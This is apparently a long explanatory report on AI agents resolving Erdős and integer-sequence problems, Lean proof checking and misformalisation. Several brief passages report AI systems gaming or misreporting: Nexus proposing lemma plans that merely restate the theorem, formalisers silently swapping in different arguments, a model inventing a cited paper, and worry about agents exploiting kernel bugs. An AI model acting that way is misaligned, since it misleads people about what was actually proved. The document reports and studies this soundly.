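At the end of a session, a checker confirms that the theorem is unchanged, and the new sketch joins the population. If AlphaProof has closed every gap, a stricter checker tests the complete proof for forbidden axioms, and the search stops. On the Erdős problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues gave up after 3,000 sessions without a proof.

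### Erdős problem 125, from statement to proof

Problem 125 comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. Let A be the set of whole numbers whose base 3 digits are all 0 or 1, which begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27. Let B be the corresponding set for base 4, which begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64. A + B is the set of sums of a member of A and a member of B. Every whole number up to 61 is such a sum, but 62 and 63 are not.

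The question is whether A + B has positive lower density. As N grows, the share of numbers below N that belong to A + B goes up and down, and the lower density is roughly the lowest level to which it keeps returning. With the definitions of the two sets abbreviated to `A` and `B`, the agent has to complete this file:

```lean
theorem erdos_125 : answer(default) ↔ 0 < (A + B).lowerDensity := by
  sorry
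```

It must replace `default` with `True` or `False`, and `sorry` with a proof.

In the example run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, the model reasoned for about five minutes, decided that the lower density is zero, and set the answer to `False`. It wrote a proof sketch with four unproved steps and passed them to AlphaProof. AlphaProof proved three of them, which were bounds on the sizes of the sets, but failed on the fourth, that the density is zero, which contained the whole difficulty. The model then split this step into two lemmas: some power of 3 lies close to some power of 4, and A + B has gaps at such places. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything in under three minutes.

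A small case shows why the two lemmas matter. The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are close together. The largest member of A below 243 is 11111 in base 3, which is 121. The largest member of B below 256 is 1111 in base 4, which is 85. Adding a member of A below 243 to a member of B below 256 therefore gives at most 206, and every other sum is at least 243. So A + B contains none of the 36 numbers from 207 to 242.

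Suppose that a power of 3 and a power of 4 were both equal to some large number M. Members of A below M would reach only about M/2, and members of B only about M/3, so their sums would stop at about 5M/6 and miss the last sixth of the numbers below M.

The same thing happens at larger scales. Each member of A is M times a top part plus a bottom part, where both parts are also in A, and the same is true of B. Each sum in A + B therefore has the form My + c, where y is in A + B and c is at most about 5M/6. If A + B contains a share d of the numbers below N, it contains at most about 5d/6 of the numbers below MN.

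No power of 3 above 1 equals a power of 4. But log 4/log 3 is irrational, so by a theorem of Dirichlet the ratio of the two powers can come as close to 1 as one likes. The small mismatch makes c slightly larger, so the proof uses the safe factor 0.99 instead of 5/6. After r repetitions, the share is at most 0.99^r, which falls towards zero as r grows, so the lower density is zero.

The proof leaves open whether the share also keeps returning to some positive level. If it does, A + B has positive upper density.

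### Nine statements out of 353

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems that Formal Conjectures held in early February 2026. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. These nine statements belong to seven numbered problems:

| Problem | What the agent settled |
|---|---|
| 12 | Two of three questions about sets in which no member divides the sum of two larger ones |
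| 26 | A more general variant, which Erdős did not pose |
| 125 | The question about lower density |
| 138 | A variant about how fast the van der Waerden numbers, which concern patterns in two-coloured whole numbers, grow |
| 152 | The main question, about sets whose pairwise sums are all different |
| 741 | Both questions, about splitting a set into two parts |
| 846 | The main question, about points in the plane with no three on a line |

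The agent answered the main question in four problems (125, 152, 741 and 846), part of another problem, and variants of two more. The answer to the second question of problem 12 also implies the answer to the first, although the agent proved the two answers separately.

The two questions in problem 12 had been open since 1970, and several mathematicians had made partial progress on them. After the agent's proofs appeared, it turned out that a small change to a construction in the original paper would have answered both. Problem 846 also followed from an argument by Reiher, Rödl and Sales, and an internal OpenAI model solved it independently. The proofs are correct, but some of these problems probably stayed open mainly because few people had worked on them.

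Each success cost a few hundred dollars in model use, plus about $60 for AlphaProof. These figures leave out the cost of the 344 statements the agent failed on, and nobody knew in advance which nine it would succeed on.

The agent also attempted conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). From 2,649 open conjectures, Gemini chose 500 that seemed interesting, not famous, and suitable for automatic proof, and translated them into Lean. A change in the Lean version eliminated eight of them. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first terms of the sequence.

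The agent proved 44 of the remaining 492, or 9%, after a manual review of the statements. One of these results gives a precise formula for how fast the number of subsets of {1, 2, …, n} with a whole-number average grows with n. Tsoukalas and colleagues think this problem had probably received little attention. General models with a simple harness have since done much better on the same set.

Outside these two collections, Nexus also resolved two of four open questions in algebraic geometry, one of which had been open for about 15 years. In optimisation, the researchers let it choose the schedule that sets the size of an algorithm's steps. It found a new schedule and a proof that the algorithm converges faster than earlier work had shown.

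### How much the extra machinery adds

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues gave the basic agent 100 independent attempts at each of the nine Erdős statements that the full agent had resolved, and it resolved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much as the basic agent on most of the others. Adding AlphaProof to the basic loop made little difference on most problems.

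The shared population of sketches helped only when several subagents worked at once. With one subagent, the full agent did worse than the basic agent.

Changing the model had a much larger effect. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic loop with two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 100 copies per problem for up to 24 hours. Neither resolved any of the nine problems, and Gemini 3.0 Flash failed even with AlphaProof's help.

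The comparison covered only the nine statements that the full agent had already resolved, so it can't show whether the basic agent would have resolved any of the other 344. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the full agent for the main run because, when they planned it, simpler loops were doing poorly on competition problems. They now expect the full agent's advantage to shrink as models improve.

Later systems have proved other statements from the same collection. *h1* (2026) lists eight, including statements related to Erdős problems 138 and 337 and three OEIS conjectures. Two of the eight formal statements had to be corrected first.

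### Dividing a theorem into lemmas

Mathematicians who formalise a long proof often start with a blueprint, a plan that lists the lemmas and how they depend on each other. The team formalising Fermat's Last Theorem works this way. Kung and colleagues' system, LEAP, uses a language model to write and revise such a plan.

LEAP first tries to prove the theorem directly, using the compile-and-repair loop. If that fails, it proposes lemmas and writes a Lean proof of the theorem that assumes them. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the lemmas. LEAP then handles each lemma the same way, proving it directly or dividing it into further lemmas. A plan succeeds only if all of its lemmas are proved. If it fails, LEAP goes back and tries another, since the theorem needs only one successful plan.

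LEAP keeps everything in one shared graph, so a lemma proved for one plan is available to all the others. Kung and colleagues compared it with a version without sharing on 60 olympiad-style problems, in two sets of 30. Sharing raised the success rate from 73% to 83% on the easier set and from 40% to 57% on the harder one. LEAP remained weak at geometry, solving 2 of the 14 geometry problems with sharing and none without it.

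Lean will accept a plan that makes no progress, such as one whose only lemma restates the theorem, because the theorem does follow from that lemma. Nexus often produced such plans, even when its instructions forbade them. LEAP uses a second call to the language model to review each plan and reject it if the lemmas are no easier than the theorem.

Without this review, LEAP failed eight times on problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam competition, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates. In one of those runs, it proposed a lemma identical to a claim two levels higher up. With the review, it succeeded within two attempts. This test covered only one problem, chosen because it was one of the hardest for LEAP, so the review may matter less on other problems.

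LEAP proved all 12 of the 2025 Putnam problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it uses, proved none in 128 single-pass attempts at each. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent also proved all 12. LEAP took 822 minutes in total, compared with 2,682 for AxiomProver and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent, though the three systems use different models. LEAP also proved the nine Erdős statements from the Nexus study, without access to the earlier proofs or the web. As with the basic agent, these statements were already known to be provable with the same model.

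Blueprints are also useful when the proof already exists in prose. Some agents find an argument in prose and leave the Lean version to another program. For example, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of the problem in January 2026 from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* describes a similar pair of agents.

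Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, built a system for this second stage. It does not look for new proofs. It takes a research paper and a list of the theorems to formalise, and divides the work between four kinds of agent:

- The blueprinter writes all the definitions and lemmas in Lean, with `sorry` for every proof.
- The reviewer compares the main theorems with the paper's.
- Each worker proves one lemma whose dependencies already have proofs.
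- The refiner repairs the blueprint when a worker or the reviewer reports a mistake in it.

Before trying to prove its lemma, a worker looks for a counterexample in small cases. It can't change the lemma's statement or another worker's work, so many workers can run at once. Across three runs, the system combined 135 contributions from workers without conflict. Zhang and colleagues think this separation is essential, because a single agent that does everything tends to drift from the intended theorem and judge its own work too leniently.

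The system formalised seven theorems from two papers related to four Erdős problems, which took 258 lemmas and theorems in all. The three runs cost $189, $257 and $624 and took between 11 and 41 hours, even with workers in parallel. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

Lean also exposed errors in the plans. One lemma implied that 1 ≤ 0, so the refiner had to add a missing condition before any worker could prove it.

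## How can a machine-checked proof prove the wrong statement?

A Lean proof establishes the statement in its file, which may not be the one mathematicians intended. A formal statement that differs from the intended one is a misformalisation.

### Old problems, new statements

Part of the case for mathematics is that generations of mathematicians have removed the ambiguities from the prose statements of its famous problems. But the Lean version of a problem may be a few months old, and perhaps only its author and a reviewer or two have read it closely. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős from Formal Conjectures, which dates only from 2025. They had AI translate the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom checked each translation.

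A small difference in convention can make a statement false. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a November post on his blog, Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem with a deliberate mistake. It amounts to this:

```lean
theorem flt (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. A Lean version that allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The file still compiles, because Lean accepts false statements and rejects only invalid proofs of them. Adding the assumptions that a, b and c are greater than 0 corrects the statement.

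Anyone who knows both Lean and number theory would notice this mistake quickly. Statements that need definitions Mathlib doesn't have are much harder to check. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in algebraic geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. An error in any of those definitions could change the meaning of the conjecture, even if the last few lines were correct.

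The decades of scrutiny a conjecture has received don't carry over to its Lean version. Lean's kernel makes it nearly certain that the proof proves the formal statement, but confidence that the statement expresses the conjecture depends on how many competent people have read it. That may be dozens for a famous conjecture stated in Mathlib and nobody for an AI translation of an obscure one.

### Four questions about an AI-made Lean proof

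Buzzard wrote his post for people who see a paper with Lean code attached and want to know what the code is worth. He proposed four questions, which Torres (2026) lists in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

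Nine days later, the same questions guided the check of the Riemann hypothesis proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A human reader has to check whether the statements match, and the mismatch can be much larger than a missing condition. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that in about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in algebra since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. This was not deception, because OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" and looked no further would wrongly assume that it did.

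Some of these gaps have since closed. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted 121 results in theoretical computer science in the collection, 22 of which lacked a full Lean proof. Their system completed three of those proofs.

Some AI-written proofs are so large that they are hard to compile. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, as Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, took 11 days and 13 million lines. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Independent checkers of the largest proofs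 therefore need access to such machines.

### What Comparator compares

Buzzard recommends Comparator for the remaining questions, whether the code proves the theorem as stated and whether it exploits a kernel bug. The Lean Language Reference also recommends it, and groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with deliberately misleading ones.

Comparator checks a submitted Lean proof against a short Lean file that people have read and trust, which contains the statement without a proof. The submission may run to millions of lines that nobody has read. Comparator tests whether the statement and every definition behind it are identical in both, so people need to read only the short file and the definitions it uses.

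Readers still have to trust that that file contains the right statement, because Comparator can only compare Lean code with other Lean code, not with prose. For Lech's conjecture, it could confirm that the code proves Corollary 5.4, but someone has to read the paper to see that Corollary 5.4 is not the main result.

The kernel is almost, but not completely, trustworthy. In July 2026 a repository appeared with a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, and the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), attributes this to a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report. An independent kernel also accepted the file, but only in a week-old version with an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. De Moura concludes that checking with a second kernel still works, provided both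 are up to date.

This was one of several bugs that people found in proof checkers that summer, according to Breitner (2026) in *Riemann con leche*. AI models had become good at finding them, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not yet seen an agent do this without being asked. He still built a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, which should leave much less room for such bugs.

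Kernel bugs are rare, and one fix protects everyone who uses the kernel. Misformalisation is harder to deal with because each statement needs its own check, and the original question is sometimes ambiguous.

### Erdős problem 741

Let A be a set of whole numbers, and let A + A be the set of sums of two members of A. Suppose that A + A has positive density. Problem 741 asks whether one can always split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density as well. (It also has a second part, which doesn't involve density.)

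As in problem 125, the difficulty is that the share of whole numbers belonging to a set can go up and down as you count higher. For example, numbers with an odd number of digits make up all the numbers from 1 to 9, about 9% of those up to 99, and about 91% of those up to 999. The share keeps swinging between roughly 1/11 and 10/11, so the set has no density in the strict sense, only an upper density of 10/11 and a lower density of 1/11.

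"Positive density" can therefore mean different things, and Adamczewski and Bloom report a different outcome for each:

| Reading of "positive density" | Can one always split A? |
|---|---|
| The share settles at a positive value (exact density) | No, AlphaProof Nexus disproved it |
| The share keeps returning to some positive level (upper density) | Yes, AlphaProof Nexus proved it |
| The share eventually stays above some positive level (lower density) | Open |

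These answers don't contradict each other, because the reading changes both what is assumed about A and what is required of its two parts. Exact density is a strict requirement, so the split fails if the share for A₁ + A₁ swings between 30% and 60% forever, even though A₁ + A₁ is large by any ordinary standard.

A mathematician can write "density" in prose and leave the reader to choose a definition, but someone writing a Lean statement has to pick one. Any of the three versions would be a reasonable translation. Bloom's website now marks problem 741 as solved, but someone interested in lower density could fairly call it open. Anyone who says AI has solved it is therefore right, but should state which definition was used.

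For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom faced the same difficulty with several other problems, including 138 and 208. He chose the version that best captured the spirit of each problem, usually the hardest. This gives every AI system the same target, but it relies on Bloom's judgment of what Erdős wanted to know.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem did OpenAI solve?

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with a Lean version of its results, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported the next day. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids:

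∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity, or thickness, and f is an external force such as gravity. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its velocity becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time.

OpenAI proved that it can, but with a force f constructed for the purpose. Most experts had been thinking about the case f = 0, in which the fluid would have to blow up by itself. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who regards the official problem as settled and the main one as unsolved. Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians proved that the blow-up disappears without the force, so the method can't extend to the unforced case. (By late November there was also an AI-assisted proof for the unforced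 case, which Torres lists as readable but incomplete.)

The official statement of the problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, does allow this solution, because its option C lets a proof of blow-up use an external force. Diego Córdoba, who had worked on forced blow-up for years, thinks this is reasonable, since every real fluid is subject to some force. But the force in the proof does not resemble real forces.

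The gap was in the prose statement of the problem, not in the Lean translation. That statement is one of the most closely studied in mathematics and had included the forced option for 26 years, yet few people had expected that option to be the part that was solved. Close study can remove the ambiguity from a question, but it doesn't guarantee that the question is the interesting one.

### Does the Lean proof match the paper?

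A separate dispute is about whether Lean checked the proof in OpenAI's long paper. OpenAI also published a Lean version, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code proves the theorem by partly different steps, so it doesn't verify the steps in the paper. They accept that the theorem is true and don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

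They begin with a toy example, the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The factorisation fails at x = 0, where p is 1 and the product is −1. ChatGPT silently used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Lean had verified the theorem, but the user's argument was still wrong.

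OpenAI's paper works through two mismatches. One is in Lemma 8.6, which solves an equation with a function F of two variables on one side and bounds the solution and its first m derivatives in terms of the derivatives of F. The paper needs m + 4 derivatives of F, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5.

The reason lies in how the two proofs add up waves. One can write F as a sum of waves with frequencies k. If F has s bounded derivatives, its wave at frequency k has size at most about |k|^(−s). Solving the equation can multiply this by up to about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m, so each term in the bound is at most about |k|^(m+1−s). In two dimensions, the sum of these terms is finite if the exponent is below −2. The paper takes s = m + 4, which gives an exponent of −3, while the Lean proof takes s = m + 5, which gives −4. Both sums are finite, but the Lean bound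 is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative. Lean accepted the final theorem, so the weaker bound was evidently strong enough.

The other mismatch is in an argument that two solutions of the equations must be the same, at a step that bounds the effect of their pressure difference. The paper's bound uses a single measure of the size of the velocity difference. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and it is proved differently, so the two are hard to compare.

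Bastounis and colleagues trace such mismatches to the way AI systems formalise proofs. The system revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, using the paper as a guide, but nothing in this procedure rewards staying close to the paper. If the written argument has a hole, the procedure even favours a different argument. Other systems show the same tendency. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a proof needs a number C at least as large as two nonnegative numbers A and B. Instead of the larger of the two, their agent chose A + B + 1, which Lean's automatic arithmetic handles more easily.

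This substitution is harmless, and the two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes paper may be too. They concern two estimates in a paper of more than 120 pages. They matter most to readers who want to use the paper's methods, for instance by citing the bound with m + 4 derivatives, which Lean has not confirmed. Those readers still need a referee. Anyone who only wants to know whether the forced equations can blow up can rely on the Lean code. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

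Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the Halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the Halting problem, so no automatic translator can be perfect for all texts. This result has little bearing on a particular statement, which an expert can often check in an afternoon.

### How often are formal statements wrong?

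Available figures for how often formal statements are faithful vary widely with the subject and with who wrote them. Chen and colleagues tested AI translation on 143 problems in theoretical computer science. Nearly all of their agent's statements compiled, but only about 57–62% were faithful to the original problem, even though the agent had reviewed them for changes in meaning. Simpler systems did worse.

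Errors in formal statements often come from the order of phrases like "for every" and "there is". Suppose the claim is that there is a constant C such that an algorithm takes at most C steps on every input. Reversing the order changes this to the claim that for every input there is a constant C such that the algorithm takes at most C steps on that input. This is true of any algorithm that stops on every input, so the Lean statement would have a trivial proof.

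Conjectures about integer sequences are less likely to be misformalised because they are so elementary. People reviewed all 44 of the sequence conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus resolved and found no misformalisation, though with so few statements the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. By contrast, two of the eight statements in *h1* needed correction. Adamczewski used the full set of 492 sequence conjectures without further checks and expects at least some of the formal statements to be wrong.

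The misformalisation rate among resolved statements matters more than the rate among all statements, and it is probably higher. Adamczewski suggests that misformalised statements are easier to resolve. A missing condition often allows a trivial counterexample, as in the version of Fermat's Last Theorem above.

Suppose that 20 statements out of 1,000 are misformalised, and that an agent resolves half of these but only 3% of the correct ones. It will resolve 10 misformalised statements and about 29 correct ones, so about a quarter of its successes will be spurious. If the correct statements are ten times harder, it will resolve only about 3 of them, and about three quarters of its successes will be spurious. In general, if a share m of the statements is misformalised, and the agent resolves a share q of those and a share p of the others, the spurious share is

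mq / (mq + (1−m)p).

The same arithmetic makes a perfect verifier so valuable on hard problems. Lean removes bad proofs, but bad statements can cause the same problem. They at least take less work to deal with, because people need to read only the statements that an agent has resolved (39 or 13 in this example, instead of 1,000), and a corrected statement stays correct for every later attempt.

A surprisingly easy proof by an agent is often a sign of an error in the formal statement. An unexpected result can also reveal a fault elsewhere, as the Collatz "disproof" revealed the bug in the kernel. If an agent can't prove one of the small test facts that accompany a new definition, the definition may be wrong.

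When a theorem is already known, a formal proof of it is also evidence that it was stated correctly. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding its statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups on the list. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If one of those definitions were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved.

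This reasoning requires knowing in advance that the theorem is true. With an open problem, nobody knows this, and a wrong definition could also turn a false conjecture into a true statement. Suspicion of easy proofs works for famous conjectures because people have a fair idea of how hard a proof should be. If an obscure conjecture that nobody has seriously attempted gets a short proof, the statement could be misformalised or the problem could be easy, and somebody has to read the statement to find out which.

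## Why did agents solve so few hard problems before May 2026?

Before May 2026, the open problems that AI systems resolved were mostly easy or obscure, and several already had published answers. Lean can't detect this because its kernel checks the reasoning in a proof, not whether the result is new or difficult. Later events suggest that harder problems went unsolved mainly because the models were too weak, and that other proposed reasons, such as gaps in Mathlib and the small number of attempts, mattered less.

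### Problems that already had answers

Bloom started his website in 2023 to track which of Erdős's questions people had answered, which was hard because Erdős had scattered them over more than a thousand papers. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because somebody had rediscovered an old proof. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke counted 685 open problems out of 1,105 at the end of October 2025. They explain that "open" roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and found none.

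Language models turned out to be good at searching the literature for solutions. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten of the problems listed as open. All ten solutions had already been published, so the announcement was evidence of GPT-5's ability to find papers, not of its ability to prove new results.

Two months later Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price thought they had gone further. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, about sums of sets of whole numbers, and described the problem as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted he had made the same mistake once before and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

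A formally proved result may not be new, as Problem 397 shows. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean prover, found a correct counterexample to this conjecture from 1980. However, the problem turned out to be nearly identical to one from a 2012 exam that helped select China's high-school team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that mathematicians rarely duplicate each other's published results in this way. They suspect it happened so often with AI because the solutions were too simple to attract attention when a human found them. For example, a 1981 paper answered problem 1089 in a passing remark, and its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

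### Erdős problem 728

Problem 728 was the first Erdős problem that the site's community accepted as solved by AI alone, with no earlier solution in print. For whole numbers a, b and n, let k = a + b − n. The problem is to find how large k can be when a!·b! divides n!·k!, where the factorial a! means 1 × 2 × … × a. Very large values of a and b give uninteresting examples, so the problem needs a condition that keeps both well below n.

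The AI proof shows that k can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n. More exactly, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, infinitely many examples have k between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The question then becomes whether one binomial coefficient divides another:

C(m+k, k) divides C(2m, m),

where C(r, s) is the number of ways to choose s objects from r.

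The proof compares the two sides one prime p at a time. By Kummer's theorem, the exponent of p in the prime factorization of C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For m = 5, C(10, 5) = 252 = 2² × 3² × 7. In base 2, 5 is 101, and adding it to itself produces two carries, which matches the factor 2². In base 3, 5 is 12, which also gives two carries, and base 7 gives one.

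For a random m from a long range, between a third and a half of the digits in base p are large enough to force a carry, so C(2m, m) is usually divisible by a high power of every small prime. The proof counts the values of m for which this fails and those for which one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. For large M, these exceptions are too few to fill the range from M to 2M, so at least one suitable m exists.

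*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* also records the history of the result. Barreto announced a proof on 4 January 2026, but the problem's wording on the website was vague, and the forum decided that he had settled only one version of it. On 5 January he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to the version the forum now thought was intended. Aristotle had a Lean proof of that version on 6 January. The mathematician Terence Tao vouched that no human had supplied the mathematics. The forum user KoishiChan, who had found earlier solutions to other problems that AI was credited with solving, found none for this one.

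The result was still modest. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as a minor one that known methods could solve. The proof's strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance. When forum members asked Pomerance about it, he replied that a small change to his argument should give a similar result, and his follow-up note went slightly further than the AI proof. Within a week of the Lean proof, AI had also solved problems 729 and 401, both of which follow from variations of the same argument.

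### Aletheia and the 700 problems

We can't tell much from these successes about how often AI failed, since people mostly announce what works. Google DeepMind provided figures that include failures. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that the site then listed as open.

Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical prose and does not use Lean. One part of it writes a solution, another looks for errors, and another revises, until the checking part approves or the attempts run out. All three parts are calls to the same kind of language model, so the check is much less reliable than Lean's. Aletheia returned 212 answers that it had approved as possibly correct, and human mathematicians graded them:

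| Verdict on the answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct only under a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, but the solution was already in print | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |
| Impossible to grade, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |
| Total | 212 |

Aletheia therefore correctly answered the intended question for 13 of the 700 problems (1.9%), and its answer was new for 4 (0.6%). It may have solved a few more that the first round of grading missed. The mathematicians in that round worked quickly to narrow the answers to 27 candidates for the experts, and most were not specialists in the relevant fields.

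Most of the 50 answers that relied on an unintended reading came from ambiguous definitions. Feng and colleagues had not given Aletheia the conventions that Bloom's site uses, and where a question allowed several readings, Aletheia tended to choose the easiest. In other cases, something was missing from the website's statement of the problem or from Erdős's own. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as worded, which was a problem of some difficulty, but the wording came from a paper in which Erdős had misstated his own question.

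Two of the four new results, for problems 654 and 1040, were only partial answers. The question in problem 654 is whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, one must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia placed half the points on the vertical axis, at heights 3ʲ and −3ʲ, and half on the horizontal axis, at positions 2ʲ and −2ʲ, for n/4 different values of j. A point on the vertical axis is equally far from 2ʲ and −2ʲ, so it has only n/4 different distances to the n/2 points on the horizontal axis. It has fewer than n/2 distances to the points on its own axis, so the total is below 3n/4. The same holds for points on the horizontal axis. A circle through four of the points would require a power of 3 to equal a power of 2, which is impossible here.

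This answers the website's question with a clear no. But Erdős had elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which rules out Aletheia's construction. Aletheia also identified and attempted this version, but its answer was wrong.

For problem 652, Aletheia found that the answer follows immediately from published theorems. Feng and colleagues considered only the solution to problem 1051 slightly more than trivial. It shows that the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … is irrational whenever the whole numbers a₁, a₂, … grow so fast that their number of digits roughly doubles at each step. Feng and colleagues thought the right expert could easily have answered the other three, and concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure.

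Grading the answers took a lot of work. Of the five mathematicians who read the first solution to problem 1051, four accepted it and one rejected it as not rigorous enough, and they still disagreed after a debate. The hardest part was finding out whether a solution had already been published. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as the team and outside experts searched the literature.

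Feng and colleagues argue that formal verification would not have helped with the misread questions or the literature. This seems right about the literature but too strong about the misreadings. Lean would have rejected the 137 wrong answers without any human effort, and an agent that starts from a fixed Lean statement can't choose an easier reading. The person who writes the statement can still misread Erdős, but one reader can check 700 short statements more easily than 212 proofs.

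### First Proof's ten lemmas

Old problems make poor tests of originality because their answers may be in the training data. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians tried to avoid this with an experiment called First Proof. They published ten questions from their own research on 5 February, kept the answers encrypted until 13 February, and invited everyone to try AI on them. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger projects, and every proof was about five pages or less (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*).

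Before publishing the questions, the team tried them on two public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models wrote confident answers to nearly everything but got only questions 9 and 10 right, and neither answer was entirely original. A published paper already contained a close variant of question 9, and the main idea for question 10 was in an earlier paper that the model did not cite. Even so, the AI's method for question 10 was faster than the one found by Tamara Kolda, who had set the question.

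The failures resemble Aletheia's. Question 3 asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution, and ruled out processes whose steps use the distribution's own formula. The models proposed a standard recipe that uses that formula. Question 2 asked for one object that works in every case, but in some attempts the models gave a different object for each case, which is much easier. In one run on question 5, the model invented a paper and cited it as the source of the result.

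Google DeepMind and OpenAI did better with their own systems:

| System | Questions with a probably correct answer | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, tested by the First Proof team | 9, 10 | None after the prompt |
| Aletheia | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Experts chose the better of two versions' answers |
| An unreleased OpenAI model | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | Staff suggested retrying promising strategies, passed on expert feedback and chose the best attempts |

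The figures for Aletheia come from Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*. The experts they consulted agreed on every answer except the one to question 8, which five of seven accepted. Aletheia gave no answer to the other four questions, an improvement on December, when most of its answers were wrong. OpenAI originally counted question 2 as well in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), but withdrew it after outside mathematicians examined the proof.

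The First Proof team did not grade the submissions or check how much humans had helped, so these results are rough. They suggest that the companies' best systems were well ahead of the public models. Together, those systems produced credible proofs for eight of the ten lemmas, but proving a lemma in five pages is far from proving a famous conjecture.

### A checker that says only yes or no

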